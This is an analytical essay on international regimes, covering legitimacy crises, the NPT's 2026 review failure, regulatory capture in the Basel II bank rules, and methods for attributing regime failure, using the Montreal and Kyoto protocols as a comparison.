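In *Global Legitimacy Crises* (2022), Sommerer, Agné and colleagues tested whether organisations lose strength after their legitimacy comes under attack. They studied 32 international organisations, half global and half regional, between 1985 and 2020. They searched international news agency reports for elite criticism and mass protests against each organisation, and found more than 6,000 relevant articles. For the European Union in 2004, for example, they counted 101 challenges from elites and 12 from mass protests. They defined a crisis as a period in which such challenges were unusually intense.

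About a third of the organisations never came close to a crisis. Crises were most common between 1995 and 2005, and they did not trend upward over the whole period.

The researchers then looked at three aspects of what they call an organisation's capacity to rule: its budget and staff, its formal authority, and the number of decisions it made. When they treated all crises alike, they found no significant effect on budgets or staff. Large cuts were more likely after crises in which most critics were non-state groups or came from within the organisation's membership. Criticism dominated by governments did not predict cuts, which is surprising because governments decide the budgets, but it did tend to precede a fall in the number of decisions.

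Some organisations gained authority after a crisis. Those that faced a wide mix of critics were more likely to do so in the longer term. Organisations with majority voting or a broad mandate were also more likely to gain authority. Sommerer and colleagues suggest that a crisis can rally an organisation's supporters and prompt officials to correct mistakes.

They conclude that organisations have become stronger after a crisis more often than not. This is weaker support for the wake-up call than it seems, because the data contain 173 large increases in budget or staff across all years and only 89 large cuts, so an organisation that grew after a crisis might have grown without one. The researchers also ran 80 tests on resources alone, covering ten versions of a crisis at four time lags for both cuts and increases, and a few would probably look significant by chance.

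The measure of a crisis is also limited, because it records public criticism rather than belief and relies on reports in English. Important organisations attract more criticism, and governments may also give them more money, which could hide any damage the criticism does. Still, the finding that crises do not generally shrink organisations is evidence against the idea that a legitimacy crisis usually leads to collapse. It doesn't settle Franck's claim, because the study did not measure whether states complied.

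Rival institutions can emerge for different reasons. New agreements among smaller groups of states multiplied around both the WTO and the UN climate convention. In their case studies, Sommerer and colleagues attribute the growth in climate agreements partly to legitimacy crises, but they attribute the rise of large regional trade agreements to deadlock among countries that wanted different things.

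### What changes public confidence?

Survey experiments can show what makes people lose confidence in an organisation, because researchers choose at random who hears the criticism. In experiments reported in 2021, Lisa Dellmuth and Jonas Tallberg tested how messages about five international organisations affected the opinions of almost 10,000 people in three countries. Criticism had more effect than praise, and messages from national governments and civil society groups had more effect than those from the organisations themselves. Messages about an organisation's procedures changed opinions, as did messages about its performance.

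A government that wants to leave a regime may therefore be able to create some of the public distrust that it later cites as its reason for leaving. But the experiments measured opinions soon after people read a short message, so they don't show how long the effect lasts or whether governments change their policies in response.

### When failure comes first

Poor performance can also destroy legitimacy. Under Buchanan and Keohane's standard it should, since an institution that can't do what it was created to do has a weaker claim to rule. If a regime is both ineffective and widely distrusted, the failure may have caused the distrust.

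Poor performance and lost legitimacy can also make each other worse. Suppose a war reduces a regime's performance by 10 points. Each point of lost performance lowers its legitimacy by 0.5 points, and each point of lost legitimacy lowers its performance by another 0.4 points. Performance then falls by a total of 10/(1 − 0.5 × 0.4), or 12.5 points. Lost legitimacy accounts for only 2.5 of these, even though legitimacy and performance fall together. If both effects were 0.9, performance would fall by about 53 points, and lost legitimacy would account for most of the decline.

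Sommerer and colleagues partly deal with this problem by looking at what happened one to four years after a crisis. The order of events is not conclusive, however, because critics may attack an organisation when they can already see it is in trouble.

Scandals offer a better test when they damage an institution's reputation without affecting most of its work. The UN's Oil-for-Food Programme let Iraq sell oil to buy food and other humanitarian goods while under sanctions. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks, and Buchanan and Keohane note that the findings raised questions about the legitimacy of the Security Council and the UN secretariat. If governments responded to such a scandal by cutting funding for unrelated UN work that was going well, lost legitimacy would probably be the reason.

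### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows only five of its members to have nuclear weapons. In return, the five promise to pursue disarmament, and all members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Critics have said from the start that this arrangement is discriminatory. India gave the inequality as a reason for refusing to join, but it also had a security motive. It had lost a war with China in 1962, and China tested a nuclear weapon two years later.

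The treaty meets some of Buchanan and Keohane's criteria better than others. Its integrity is doubtful, because the five nuclear powers still have their weapons more than half a century after promising to pursue disarmament. It does better on comparative benefit. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, argues that the treaty helped prevent a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states and would be extraordinarily difficult to rebuild.

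Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet every few years to review it, and they adopt a final document only if nobody objects. *Is the NPT too big to fail?* (Gaillot, 2026) lists some earlier successes. Members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, agreed on 13 steps towards disarmament in 2000 and adopted a 64-point action plan in 2010. The conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without an agreed document.

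The most recent NPT review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, during a fragile ceasefire in the war between Iran and the United States. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), a major reason for its failure was a sentence in the draft declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats said the United States insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw that there was no consensus and never submitted the draft for adoption.

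Unequal obligations alone cannot explain these failures, because the inequality was just as great when earlier conferences succeeded. Some of the states that blocked agreement were also not the ones complaining about inequality. The United States blocked it in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia in 2022 over references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, therefore blames a single regional dispute each time.

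However, the complaint has become better founded. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that the five nuclear powers forced the removal of language calling on them to begin disarmament negotiations. It names the Iran conflict as the main cause of the conference's failure but says another dispute might have ended the conference otherwise. This counterfactual is plausible but hard to check.

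The consensus rule also makes a failed conference poor evidence of what most members believe. About 130 states took part in 2026. If each had a 1 per cent chance of refusing the final text, independently of the others, the chance of consensus would have been about 27 per cent.

The evidence on whether complaints lead states to leave is mixed. In 2017, 122 states adopted a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for all its members. This fits the legitimacy explanation, because the new treaty removes the NPT's inequality. But its supporters have stayed in the NPT, which still has 190 or 191 parties, depending on whether one accepts North Korea's withdrawal. No other state has left. Wan (2026) warns in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* that the NPT could instead fade into irrelevance while its membership stays the same.

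Near-universal membership doesn't prove that states consider the treaty fair. A government may resent the inequality and still stay, because leaving could encourage its neighbours to build nuclear weapons or lead other states to suspect that it plans to build its own.

The failures themselves seem to cause some of the damage to legitimacy. The European Leadership Network's *When the cornerstone cracks* describes a growing loss of confidence in the review process after two conferences without an agreed outcome. Viet called the third failure "disastrous for this regime".

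The next review conference is due in 2031. If unequal obligations are driving states away, some states that face no nuclear threat will probably start to refuse new inspections or leave, and be willing to return if the nuclear powers disarm. If security is the main reason, most of the states that leave will probably have a nuclear-armed rival or no longer trust an ally to protect them.

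## How can capture be recognised?

Critics who deny a regime's right to rule often also claim that someone else secretly runs it, for example that banks write the banking rules or that one powerful government decides who gets a loan. This accusation is easy to make because companies and governments try to influence almost every regime, and almost any rule benefits some of them more than others.

### What counts as capture

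A regime is captured when a narrow interest steadily turns it away from its public purpose, but an interest can get its way without doing that. Suppose a fisheries commission raises its quota from 100,000 to 140,000 tonnes after boat owners ask it to. The request is lobbying, which may fail and may even be justified. If the owners' records showed more fish than scientists had thought, the commission was using the owners' expertise. If it also closed a spawning ground that conservationists wanted to protect, the two sides compromised. If it gave up on the lower quota because it could not afford patrol boats, the regime was weak. It is capture if the owners repeatedly obtain quotas that the stock cannot sustain, for instance by choosing which scientists advise the commission.

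*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets a standard of proof for claims of capture. An analyst has to give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, and then show that policy moved away from it and towards the special interest. The analyst also has to show that the interest group intended this shift and that its actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of it, so a motive alone is not enough. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised an American railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new railway commission, because he expected the commission to increasingly take the railways' view. Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it only records a prediction.

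New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this standard exceptionally demanding, because it is hard to say what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss's best example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could enter the American market, but even there they find no firm proof that the airlines caused its policy. They accept that they may miss real cases, because they think false accusations are currently more common. Their standard suits someone explaining a past failure, but a government deciding whether to limit its officials' contact with banks can reasonably act on weaker evidence.

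They also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, the public still benefits from the regulation, though less than it should. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system. Evidence that an industry has influenced a regime is therefore not enough to justify abolishing it.

### How it works between states

Mattli and Woods, in *The Politics of Global Regulation* (2009), argue that special interests can capture regulation most easily at the global level. One reason is that few outsiders can check technical claims. In 2010 the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a lobby for large banks, estimated that raising banks' capital requirements by two percentage points would cut economic output in the euro area, the United States and Japan by 3.1 per cent by 2015. Regulators, who had the staff to make their own estimate,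 put the loss at 0.38 per cent over five years. Most voters and small banks lacked the means to make such an estimate.

An interest group can also gain influence through the people who take part in negotiations. A government may include company employees in its delegation, and whoever helps write the first draft affects which options the others discuss. People may also move between government and lobbying jobs. One regulator who worked on the bank rules of 2010 had been head of regulatory policy at the investment bank Merrill Lynch until 2008, and former central bankers chaired IIF working groups. Such careers show that the banks had access, but not that they changed any particular decision. Funding is another source of influence, because an organisation with only a few large funders has reason not to displease them.

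Mattli and Woods think two things together limit capture. One is an open procedure, with public meetings, several ways for outsiders to take part, and oversight. The other is organised demand for change from the people whom the existing rules harm. These people need to know how capture harms them, have allies with money and expertise, and share an idea of what the rules should be. If a committee invites comments on a 500-page draft that only banks can afford to analyse, the banks may still get their way even though the procedure is open.

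Lall (2011), in *From failure to failure*, adds that groups that hear about a plan early have an advantage, because regulators find an approach harder to abandon the longer they work on it. This advantage largely disappears if well-informed legislators can reject the result.

### The Basel II bank rules

The Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and banking supervisors, sets standards for bank capital. Until shortly before Lall wrote, its members came from only about a dozen rich countries. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, and it absorbs losses before a bank fails. Banks prefer to hold less of it because borrowed money is cheaper. The Committee's first accord, Basel I (1988), required a bank to have capital equal to 8 per cent of its assets after weighting them by risk. Company loans had a weight of 100 per cent, so a loan of €100 million required €8 million of capital.

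In 1999 the Committee published three aims for a new accord: to at least maintain the overall level of capital, make competition between banks more equal, and cover more kinds of risk. Lall compared the Committee's early proposals with the lobbies' requests and the final accord of 2004.

| Subject | Early proposal | Lobbies' request | Final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loans | Use outside credit ratings | Let large banks use their own risk models | Large banks may use their own models |
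| Credit derivatives (contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults) | An extra capital charge | No extra charge | No extra charge |
| Losses from changing market prices | A standard formula | Banks' own models | Banks' own models |
| Securitised loans (bundles of loans sold in slices) | A weight of 20 per cent for the safest slices | Lower weights | 7 per cent for banks using their own models |

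For the safest slices, the last change cut the capital behind €100 million of assets from €1.6 million to €0.56 million. An official 2006 study estimated that banks using their own models could reduce their capital by up to 26.7 per cent, while banks on the standard approach would need 1.7 per cent more. Both results contradicted the Committee's aims.

The IIF began pressing for banks' own loan models in November 1997, before the Committee had announced its review. It had held confidential talks with the Committee since 1995, and Lall reports that its managing director was a close friend of the official who chaired the Committee from 1998 to 2003. Regulators were sceptical at first. In 1998 economists at the Bank of England found "significant hurdles" to using the models, and the 1999 draft covered them in only a few paragraphs. But by mid-2000 every member of the Committee had accepted the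 idea.

Small banks and developing countries mostly learned of this from the second draft, in 2001. An officer of an American association of small banks told Lall that the approach was "already set in stone". India's central bank warned that banks in developing countries would need significantly more capital. When five large developing countries protested at a closed meeting in 2002, the chairman accused them of trying to derail the process. The treatment of loans changed little between 2001 and 2004.

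### Does Basel II meet the standard?

The Committee's 1999 aims are a good account of the public interest because it published them before it knew the result. A critic could still dispute them, for example by arguing that banks with less capital can lend more cheaply. The drafts and official studies show a shift away from those aims. The size of the shift is less certain, because banks had learned to avoid Basel I and capital was already falling and might have fallen further without a new accord.

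The lobbies clearly pushed for the shift, and the order of events suggests that they succeeded. A former Committee member told Lall that the industry had convinced regulators to require too little capital for instruments such as credit derivatives, adding that "in good times, it's hard to go against the banks". But the regulators could have made an honest mistake. In *Making Good Financial Regulation*, the former British regulator Clive Briault names "collective intellectual failure" as an alternative to capture.

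Regulators had evidence that banks' models of market losses could fail. Losses were meant to exceed a model's limit on only one trading day in a hundred, yet Bankers Trust, an American bank, reported five such days in a single quarter. The International Monetary Fund had also criticised such models in December 1998. This makes it hard to argue that nobody could have known better, though some regulators may have weighed the evidence badly without any pressure.

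Lall also considers whether American power explains Basel II. He argues that it doesn't, because the accord put regional American banks at a disadvantage, for which Congress criticised the regulators. This evidence is inconclusive, since a government may care more about its largest banks than its small ones. The fact that large European banks also gained is stronger evidence against the explanation. Another theory is that governments look for agreements that a broad coalition at home will ratify, but Basel II favoured one group and needed no meaningful ratification.

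The bank rules that followed the financial crisis are another test case. In 2008 and 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, took charge of bank reform and demanded stricter rules. The Basel Committee worked out the details in 2010, and the banks obtained several concessions, including a delay until at least 2018 before a new limit on total borrowing would bind. The banks and their lobbies were much the same throughout, so the move from the G20 to the Committee may well have helped them. But public anger was fading at the same time, which could also explain the concessions. The minimum for the best-quality capital still rose from 2 to 4.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets, so if this was capture, it looks like the weak kind.

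Basel II meets most of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. The standard also requires the industry to have knowingly pushed the rules away from the public interest, and this remains unproven. The IIF openly said that the models would help banks to maximise shareholder value, but it also said that the models measured risk better, and its members may have believed this. Capture is still the most likely explanation of the changes to the rules on derivatives and securitised loans, where regulators gave up protection against risks they had set out to cover.

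### When the narrow interest is a state

A powerful member state can also use a regime for its own ends. In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), the political scientist Randall Stone argued that the International Monetary Fund works by two sets of rules. Its formal procedures apply in ordinary cases, but when a case matters greatly to the United States, the US government takes informal control and can obtain easier terms for a borrower it favours. Other members tolerate this because the Fund would be worth much less to them without the United States.

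The International Monetary Fund's own lending standards can serve as the measure of the public interest, and easier terms for favoured borrowers depart from them. Statistics alone cannot show who caused the departure, because the Fund's staff may go easy on an American ally without being asked. Records of American officials intervening in particular loans could show this. Even then, the arrangement is partly a compromise if the other members knowingly accept occasional interference in exchange for American participation.

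In *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), Lall tested whether organisations perform better when member states interfere less. He argued that states create an organisation for a common purpose but are later tempted to use it for national ends. He studied 53 organisations, most of them working on development, health, education, the environment or humanitarian aid. He measured their performance using assessments by the British, Australian, Dutch, Swedish and Danish governments, which covered results, costs and responsiveness.

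Lall scored each organisation's autonomy in practice from 0 to 6. In a survey, he asked whether its staff proposed policies, drafted the budget and prepared the agenda, and whether its governing body decided by majority vote or needed unanimity. He added two measures of income from non-state sources. He calculated a second score from the organisation's written rules.

Autonomy in practice went with better performance in all six of his main regressions, and the relationship was statistically significant in five. On a combined performance scale from 0 to 100, one more point of autonomy went with a score about 11 points higher. Autonomy on paper had no significant relationship with performance. The two autonomy scores had a correlation of only 0.35. (Lall calls this statistically insignificant, but with 53 organisations a correlation of that size would normally be significant.)

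States may give more autonomy to organisations that already perform well, a kind of endogeneity that also complicates research on design. To address this, Lall estimated how performance varied with the part of autonomy that comes from technically complex work, and the result held. The method assumes that technical work affects performance only through autonomy. He admits that nobody can verify this, and highly trained staff might do better work regardless of autonomy.

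Lall argues that technical complexity can protect an institution from governments, which struggle to interfere in work they do not understand. In the Basel case, complexity seems to have had the opposite effect. Large banks understood capital rules at least as well as the regulators did, so complexity gave no protection against them.

Two food agencies in Rome illustrate how interference can appear as a gap between an agency's formal powers and its practice. The constitution of the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) lets its head propose policies and its governing bodies vote by majority. In practice, committees of state delegates make most of the proposals, and decisions almost always need consensus. The World Food Programme has similar formal freedom and uses it. During the Cold War, its staff pushed through projects in Cuba and Vietnam despite informal American opposition.

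In 1954 the major food exporters, led by the United States, persuaded the FAO's council to adopt guidelines against food aid that displaced commercial imports. The exporters clearly acted to protect their sales, and the public interest can be defined by the FAO's founding aim of ending hunger. It is harder to show that the guidelines shifted policy away from that aim. Critics said they defeated the purpose of food aid, but cheap food from abroad can also ruin local farmers. The exporters had also blocked a plan for a world food reserve in 1946, which shows that they could stop a new policy but not that they redirected an existing one.

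Lall's statistics measure how free an organisation is, not whose interests its policies serve, so they don't prove capture either. An organisation with little autonomy may be deadlocked between rival states rather than captured by one of them.

### Two common errors

Analysts often infer capture from who benefited. The economist George Stigler, who made capture theory famous, wrote that researchers should deduce a policy's intended effects from its actual ones. Another economist, Roger Noll, replied that nearly every regulation makes somebody better off, so anyone who looks for winners will almost certainly find them.

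Suppose an industry has captured 10 of 100 rules. All 10 benefit it, but so do 30 of the other 90, perhaps because large companies can afford safety equipment more easily than small competitors. An analyst who treats benefit to the industry as proof of capture will be wrong about 30 of the 40 rules that benefit it.

Analysts can also make the opposite error and miss capture when the industry has shaped what officials think is feasible. Carpenter and Moss discuss this as cultural capture, in which officials come to share an industry's assumptions, perhaps without noticing. In July 2009 the IIF demanded that any new capital rules keep the basic approach of Basel II. The Committee then raised the minimum amounts of capital but never questioned the use of banks' own models to measure risk. An analyst who compared only the first and last drafts of the new rules would find no shift on this point.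 The same could happen wherever companies know more than their regulators, as AI companies often do.

But an analyst who blames hidden influence for every industry-friendly idea can never be proved wrong, so Carpenter and Moss apply the same standard of proof here. Analysts can look for options that officials favoured before they had close contact with the industry. In 1993 the Basel Committee proposed its standard formula for losses from changing market prices. It began its confidential talks with the IIF in early 1995 and endorsed the banks' models that April, although its own tests had shown that the models gave very different capital requirements for the same assets. An analyst who started with the 1999 draft of Basel II would have missed this change, because by then the Committee treated the models as settled.

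## How do analysts decide which cause made a regime fail?

Failed regimes usually had several things wrong with them. A fisheries commission may face a malign problem, own no patrol boats and take its scientific advice from boat owners, all at the same time. Statistics on other regimes are only a limited guide to which of these made it fail.

### Averages and single cases

In a single case, Mitchell notes, all of a regime's features are present at once, so it is hard to tell the "active ingredients" from the features that made no difference. Comparing many regimes can separate them, but it shows only a factor's average effect, which may be little help in explaining any one failure.

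In the earlier example of 200 regimes, penalties raised the success rate on hard problems from 30 to 40 per cent. Out of 100 such regimes without penalties, 70 fail. If penalties never do harm, they would have saved 10 of those 70, or 14 per cent. But penalties might also ruin some regimes, for instance by driving members away. In the extreme case, they would have saved 40 of the 70 failures, or 57 per cent, and ruined all 30 successes. In both cases, penalties raise the success rate by 10 points. The chance that a particular regime failed for lack of penalties is therefore between 14 and 57 per cent, and only evidence about that regime can narrow the range.

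### Would it have failed anyway?

Analysts usually judge a single case by the but-for test, which lawyers also use. A factor caused the failure if the regime would not have failed without it.

The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own, which is called overdetermination. Suppose a commission can set a quota only by unanimous vote, one small member objects to any quota, and the states with the largest fleets would ignore one anyway. Under majority voting, the large fleets would still have overfished, and if they had been willing to comply, the small member would still have blocked the quota. By the but-for test, neither the voting rule nor the large fleets caused the failure, although fixing both would have prevented it. Breitmeier and colleagues suggest that this happens in practice, and that once either a demanding voting rule or the power of reluctant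 states has made a regime ineffective, the other does little further damage.

A better test is whether the factor belongs to a set of conditions that was enough to cause the failure, but would not have been enough without that factor. A unanimity rule and one objector form such a set, and so do large fleets and their refusal to comply, so all four count as causes. A reformer still has to deal with both sets, because either one would be enough to make the regime fail.

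A second cause may also have been enough to produce the failure without the first. At the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the dispute over Iran prevented agreement, but another dispute might have done so in its absence. An analyst can consistently say that the Iran dispute ended the talks and that they would probably have failed without it, but people who make only one of these claims often seem to disagree with people who make the other.

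### Why blame can't always be divided

People often want to know how much of a failure was due to each cause. Suppose regimes succeed at these rates:

| | Well-understood problem | Poorly understood problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Benign problem** | 80% | 60% |
| **Malign problem** | 60% | 10% |

Malignancy and uncertainty together lower the success rate by 70 points. If the analyst adds malignancy first, it accounts for 20 points (from 80 to 60) and uncertainty for the other 50 (from 60 to 10). If the analyst adds uncertainty first, it accounts for 20 points and malignancy for 50. The table doesn't show which order is right.

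The but-for test does not help either. Removing malignancy from the worst case would raise the success rate by 50 points, and so would removing uncertainty. These two effects add up to 100 points, but there are only 70 to explain.

One solution is to average each factor's contribution over the possible orders, which gives each factor 35 points. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a coalition's gains among its members. It is a reasonable convention for sharing a bill, but the shares depend on how the analyst lists the causes. Suppose someone splits malignancy into two conditions that do harm only when both are present. The regimes are unchanged, but there are now three factors and six possible orders, and the average for uncertainty falls from 35 to 30 points.

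Each cause has a well-defined share of a failure when the effects add up. If the success rate in the worst cell were 40 per cent instead of 10, each factor would lower the rate by 20 points, whichever was counted first. In the Oslo-Seattle data, however, malignancy and uncertainty seemed to do much more harm together than their separate effects would add up to. If so, an analyst can describe what each would have done alone and what they did together, but calling malignancy "half the reason" for a failure has no definite meaning.

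### Process tracing

Researchers use process tracing to find out what happened in a single case. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence, chosen in light of the researcher's questions and hypotheses. It starts with careful description. One of Collier's examples is Nina Tannenwald's study of why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in the crises after 1945. She attributed this to a "nuclear taboo" that grew out of public horror at the bombing of Japan. Before she could test this explanation against rival ones, she had to establish that the horror was real, how far it had spread and whether it amounted to a taboo.

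Collier distinguishes four kinds of test. A hypothesis must pass a hoop test to survive, but passing does not prove it. Passing a smoking-gun test confirms a hypothesis, while failing one weakens it only slightly. A straw-in-the-wind test makes a hypothesis slightly more or less likely. A doubly decisive test, which is rare in social science, confirms one hypothesis and eliminates the others.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, makes these tests easier to compare. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that capture raised a fishing quota. The analyst then finds a letter showing that boat owners drafted the new rule, and estimates that such a letter would exist in 60 per cent of cases with capture and 10 per cent of cases without it. In 100 cases of each kind, 60 with capture and 10 without would have a letter, so the probability of capture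 rises to 60 out of 70, or about 86 per cent.

The result depends on the starting probability. If only one quota increase in ten involves capture, the same letter raises the probability of capture from 10 to 40 per cent. The result also depends on the analyst's guess about how often owners draft the rule when there is no capture. If they do so in 30 per cent of those cases, perhaps because the commission is short of staff, the letter raises a starting probability of 50 per cent to only 67 per cent.

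The table applies Bayes' rule to the four tests, again starting from 50 per cent. The probabilities are illustrative.

| Test and evidence | Chance of finding it with capture | Chance without capture | Probability of capture if found | Probability if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind: owners praised the new quota | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop: owners contacted officials before the change | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
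| Smoking gun: a memo admits that officials ignored the science to please owners | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |
| Doubly decisive: full minutes show officials giving way to owners | 95% | 1% | 99% | 5% |

Not finding a smoking gun barely weakens the case for capture, because most captured officials would not write such a memo. Evidence is often less clear than these labels suggest. Mahoney notes that when there is considerable doubt about a hoop or smoking-gun test, it becomes a straw in the wind. For example, an analyst might not know whether the commission kept a record of every meeting with owners.

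Several pieces of evidence can together strongly support a diagnosis, but only if they are independent. Two letters from different owners, each six times as likely if the regime was captured as if it was not, raise the probability of capture from 50 to 97 per cent, while a newspaper report based on the first letter would not raise it any further.

In a 2019 addendum, Collier agreed with the political scientist Sherry Zaks that rival explanations are not always mutually exclusive. Evidence of capture does not necessarily count against poor design, because the owners may have captured the commission through a badly designed voting rule. In the example, the analyst compared capture with no capture, which are mutually exclusive. Comparing capture with poor design would have left out the possibility that both caused the failure.

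### Looking for combinations

In qualitative comparative analysis, which the sociologist Charles Ragin developed, the researcher codes each condition as present or absent, groups cases with the same combination and sees which groups succeeded. The researcher then drops conditions that make no difference. For example, if regimes with good knowledge and majority voting succeed on both malign and benign problems, the researcher leaves malignancy out of the explanation for their success.

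Breitmeier and colleagues applied this to the Oslo-Seattle regimes. One combination that changed behaviour was good knowledge of the problem, majority voting and a balance of power that favoured states pressing for action. For malign problems, they also tested a broader score for institutional capacity in place of the voting rule. In that test, good knowledge with either a favourable balance of power or high capacity was enough to change behaviour, but all three were needed to come close to solving the problem.

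If this is right, a weak leader does not by itself explain why a regime failed to change behaviour on a malign problem that states understood well, because strong institutions could have made up for weak leadership. An analyst can compare a failed regime with each recipe to see what was missing.

However, the recipes are based on very few cases. Four yes-or-no conditions give 16 possible combinations, but the researchers had only 18 to 32 usable cases for each main analysis. For malign problems, they accepted combinations supported by as few as two cases. They also had to turn graded scores into yes or no, so moving the cut-off for malignancy, for example, could put a regime in a different group and change the recipe. Breitmeier and colleagues present the results as leads for further research, and the evidence supports little more than that.

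### Asking the experts

Researchers can also ask specialists how much a regime contributed to a result, as they did for the International Regimes Database. Young reports that the regime had a significant or very strong influence in 52 per cent of the cases where problems had improved.

Each answer depends on a judgement about what would have happened without a given cause, so it is open to hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was. An expert asked in 1984 why the talks on the ozone layer were failing could have pointed to European opposition, industry lobbying and uncertain science. Three years later, after the Montreal Protocol was signed, the same expert might have described all three as obstacles that skilled diplomats were bound to overcome.

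Using two experts catches individual mistakes but not hindsight bias. If researchers cannot limit the experts to documents from before the outcome, they can ask the experts to explain first how the opposite outcome could have happened.

### Why Montreal succeeded and Kyoto disappointed

Analysts arguing about why regimes fail usually compare the ozone and climate treaties. Both problems involve long-lasting gases from many countries, and the United States was a leading source of both. Yet the Montreal Protocol nearly eliminated the chemicals it covers, while the Kyoto Protocol had at most a small effect on emissions. Dates help analysts test explanations for this difference, because a cause has to come before its effect.

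| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | Two chemists argue that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, threaten the ozone layer |
| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most spray cans |
| 1983–84 | The United States asks other countries for a similar ban, and the talks stall |
| 1985 | Scientists report a 40 per cent loss of ozone over Antarctica since 1957 |
| 1986 | A major scientific review predicts large losses, and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, supports an international freeze |
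| September 1987 | States agree in Montreal to halve CFCs by 1998 |
| 1988 | A panel set up by NASA names CFCs as the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole |
| 1990 | Members agree to phase out several CFCs completely |
| July 1997 | The US Senate votes 95–0 against a climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or set no limits for developing countries |
| December 1997 | States adopt the Kyoto Protocol |
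| 2001 | President George W. Bush rejects it |
| 2005 | Kyoto enters into force without the United States |

**National costs and benefits.** Sunstein (2007) argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the Montreal Protocol succeeded and the Kyoto Protocol failed largely because of American decisions, which he explains by the costs and benefits the United States expected at home. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of $3,575 billion, mostly by preventing skin cancer. Even if no other country complied, the benefits would be $1,373 billion. Prominent studies suggested that the United States would lose from Kyoto even if every member complied.

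This explanation passes a hoop test only if American officials believed the ozone treaty was worthwhile before they committed to it, and they did. In 1987, when the White House budget office was resisting strong controls, a study by the president's economic advisers helped settle the dispute by finding that the benefits far outweighed the costs. A senior participant called the study a major break, though that recollection dates from after the treaty had succeeded.

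The evidence on Kyoto is less clear. One of the main economic studies Sunstein cites dates from 2000, so it cannot have influenced the Senate's vote in 1997, though it may reflect what senators already believed. Some studies under President Clinton had found low costs, but Sunstein says few people accepted them, even within the government.

National costs and benefits also explain Europe less well. Britain resisted deep cuts in 1987, although its citizens would have benefited from less skin cancer too. Its position followed the interests of Imperial Chemical Industries, a large CFC producer. By 1990 the company had seen a market for substitutes, and both it and the European Community had come to favour stronger controls. That looks more like the influence of one firm than a national calculation, though it is far from proof of capture.

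**Industrial substitutes.** DuPont changed its position in 1986, apparently after progress on safer chemicals, so the timing fits. But American industry then wanted only a freeze, and the treaty required a 50 per cent cut. Substitutes can explain why companies did not fight harder, but not why the treaty went so far. They were also partly a result of policy, because the 1978 ban had given American firms a reason to look for alternatives and a treaty was likely to create a world market for them.

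**Scientific consensus.** The discovery of the ozone hole and the 1986 review came early enough to influence the talks. Sunstein also lists the 1988 panel among the findings that prepared the way for Montreal, but it reported after states had signed, so it can help explain only the later tightening. Agreement among scientists was not sufficient, because European governments had access to the same research in 1987 and wanted only a freeze. The United States also banned spray cans before there was a consensus.

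**American leadership.** The 50 per cent figure was a compromise between an American proposal for 95 per cent and the European freeze, which is good evidence that American pressure made the treaty stricter. But leadership alone did not produce an agreement. The United States was already pressing for controls in 1983 and 1984, when the talks stalled, and its proposals then would have cost it little and Europe a great deal. The United States also led partly because it expected to gain, so leadership does not really compete with national costs and benefits as an explanation.

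The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. Barrett puts more weight than Sunstein on enforcement and on leakage, the movement of production to countries outside the agreement. DuPont also warned that producers might relocate if the agreement was too narrow. The restrictions cannot explain the earlier American ban of 1978, but they may explain why so many countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after members had also agreed to pay for developing countries' costs. Both the restrictions and the funding agreement were in place by then, so the dates cannot show which one persuaded the two countries to join, though letters or minutes from their governments might.

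The expected gain to the United States is therefore the best-supported explanation of American policy on ozone. The evidence also supports the claims that this policy made the treaty more demanding through American pressure, and that substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals were one reason the expected costs were low. Trade restrictions remain a plausible reason for the treaty's wide membership. The science helped but was not enough on its own.

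The agency's forecasts also show why it is hard to say how much the Montreal Protocol itself achieved.

| Expected loss of ozone | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 15.7% | 50% |
| The United States acts alone | 10.4% | 49% |
| Montreal Protocol | 1.9% | 1.2% |

On these figures, the United States acting alone would have delayed the damage but not prevented it. But several other countries also reduced CFCs before the treaty required them to, so the outcome without the protocol would probably have been better than in the middle row.

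Kyoto's disappointment seems to have had more than one sufficient cause. The United States stayed out, and China and India, whose emissions were growing fast, had no limits. Either gap would have left a large part of the world's emissions uncontrolled. The two were connected, since the Senate had objected to a treaty without limits for developing countries. Bush rejected the protocol four years before it took effect, so poor compliance among its members cannot explain the American refusal, though fear that others would not comply could have contributed.

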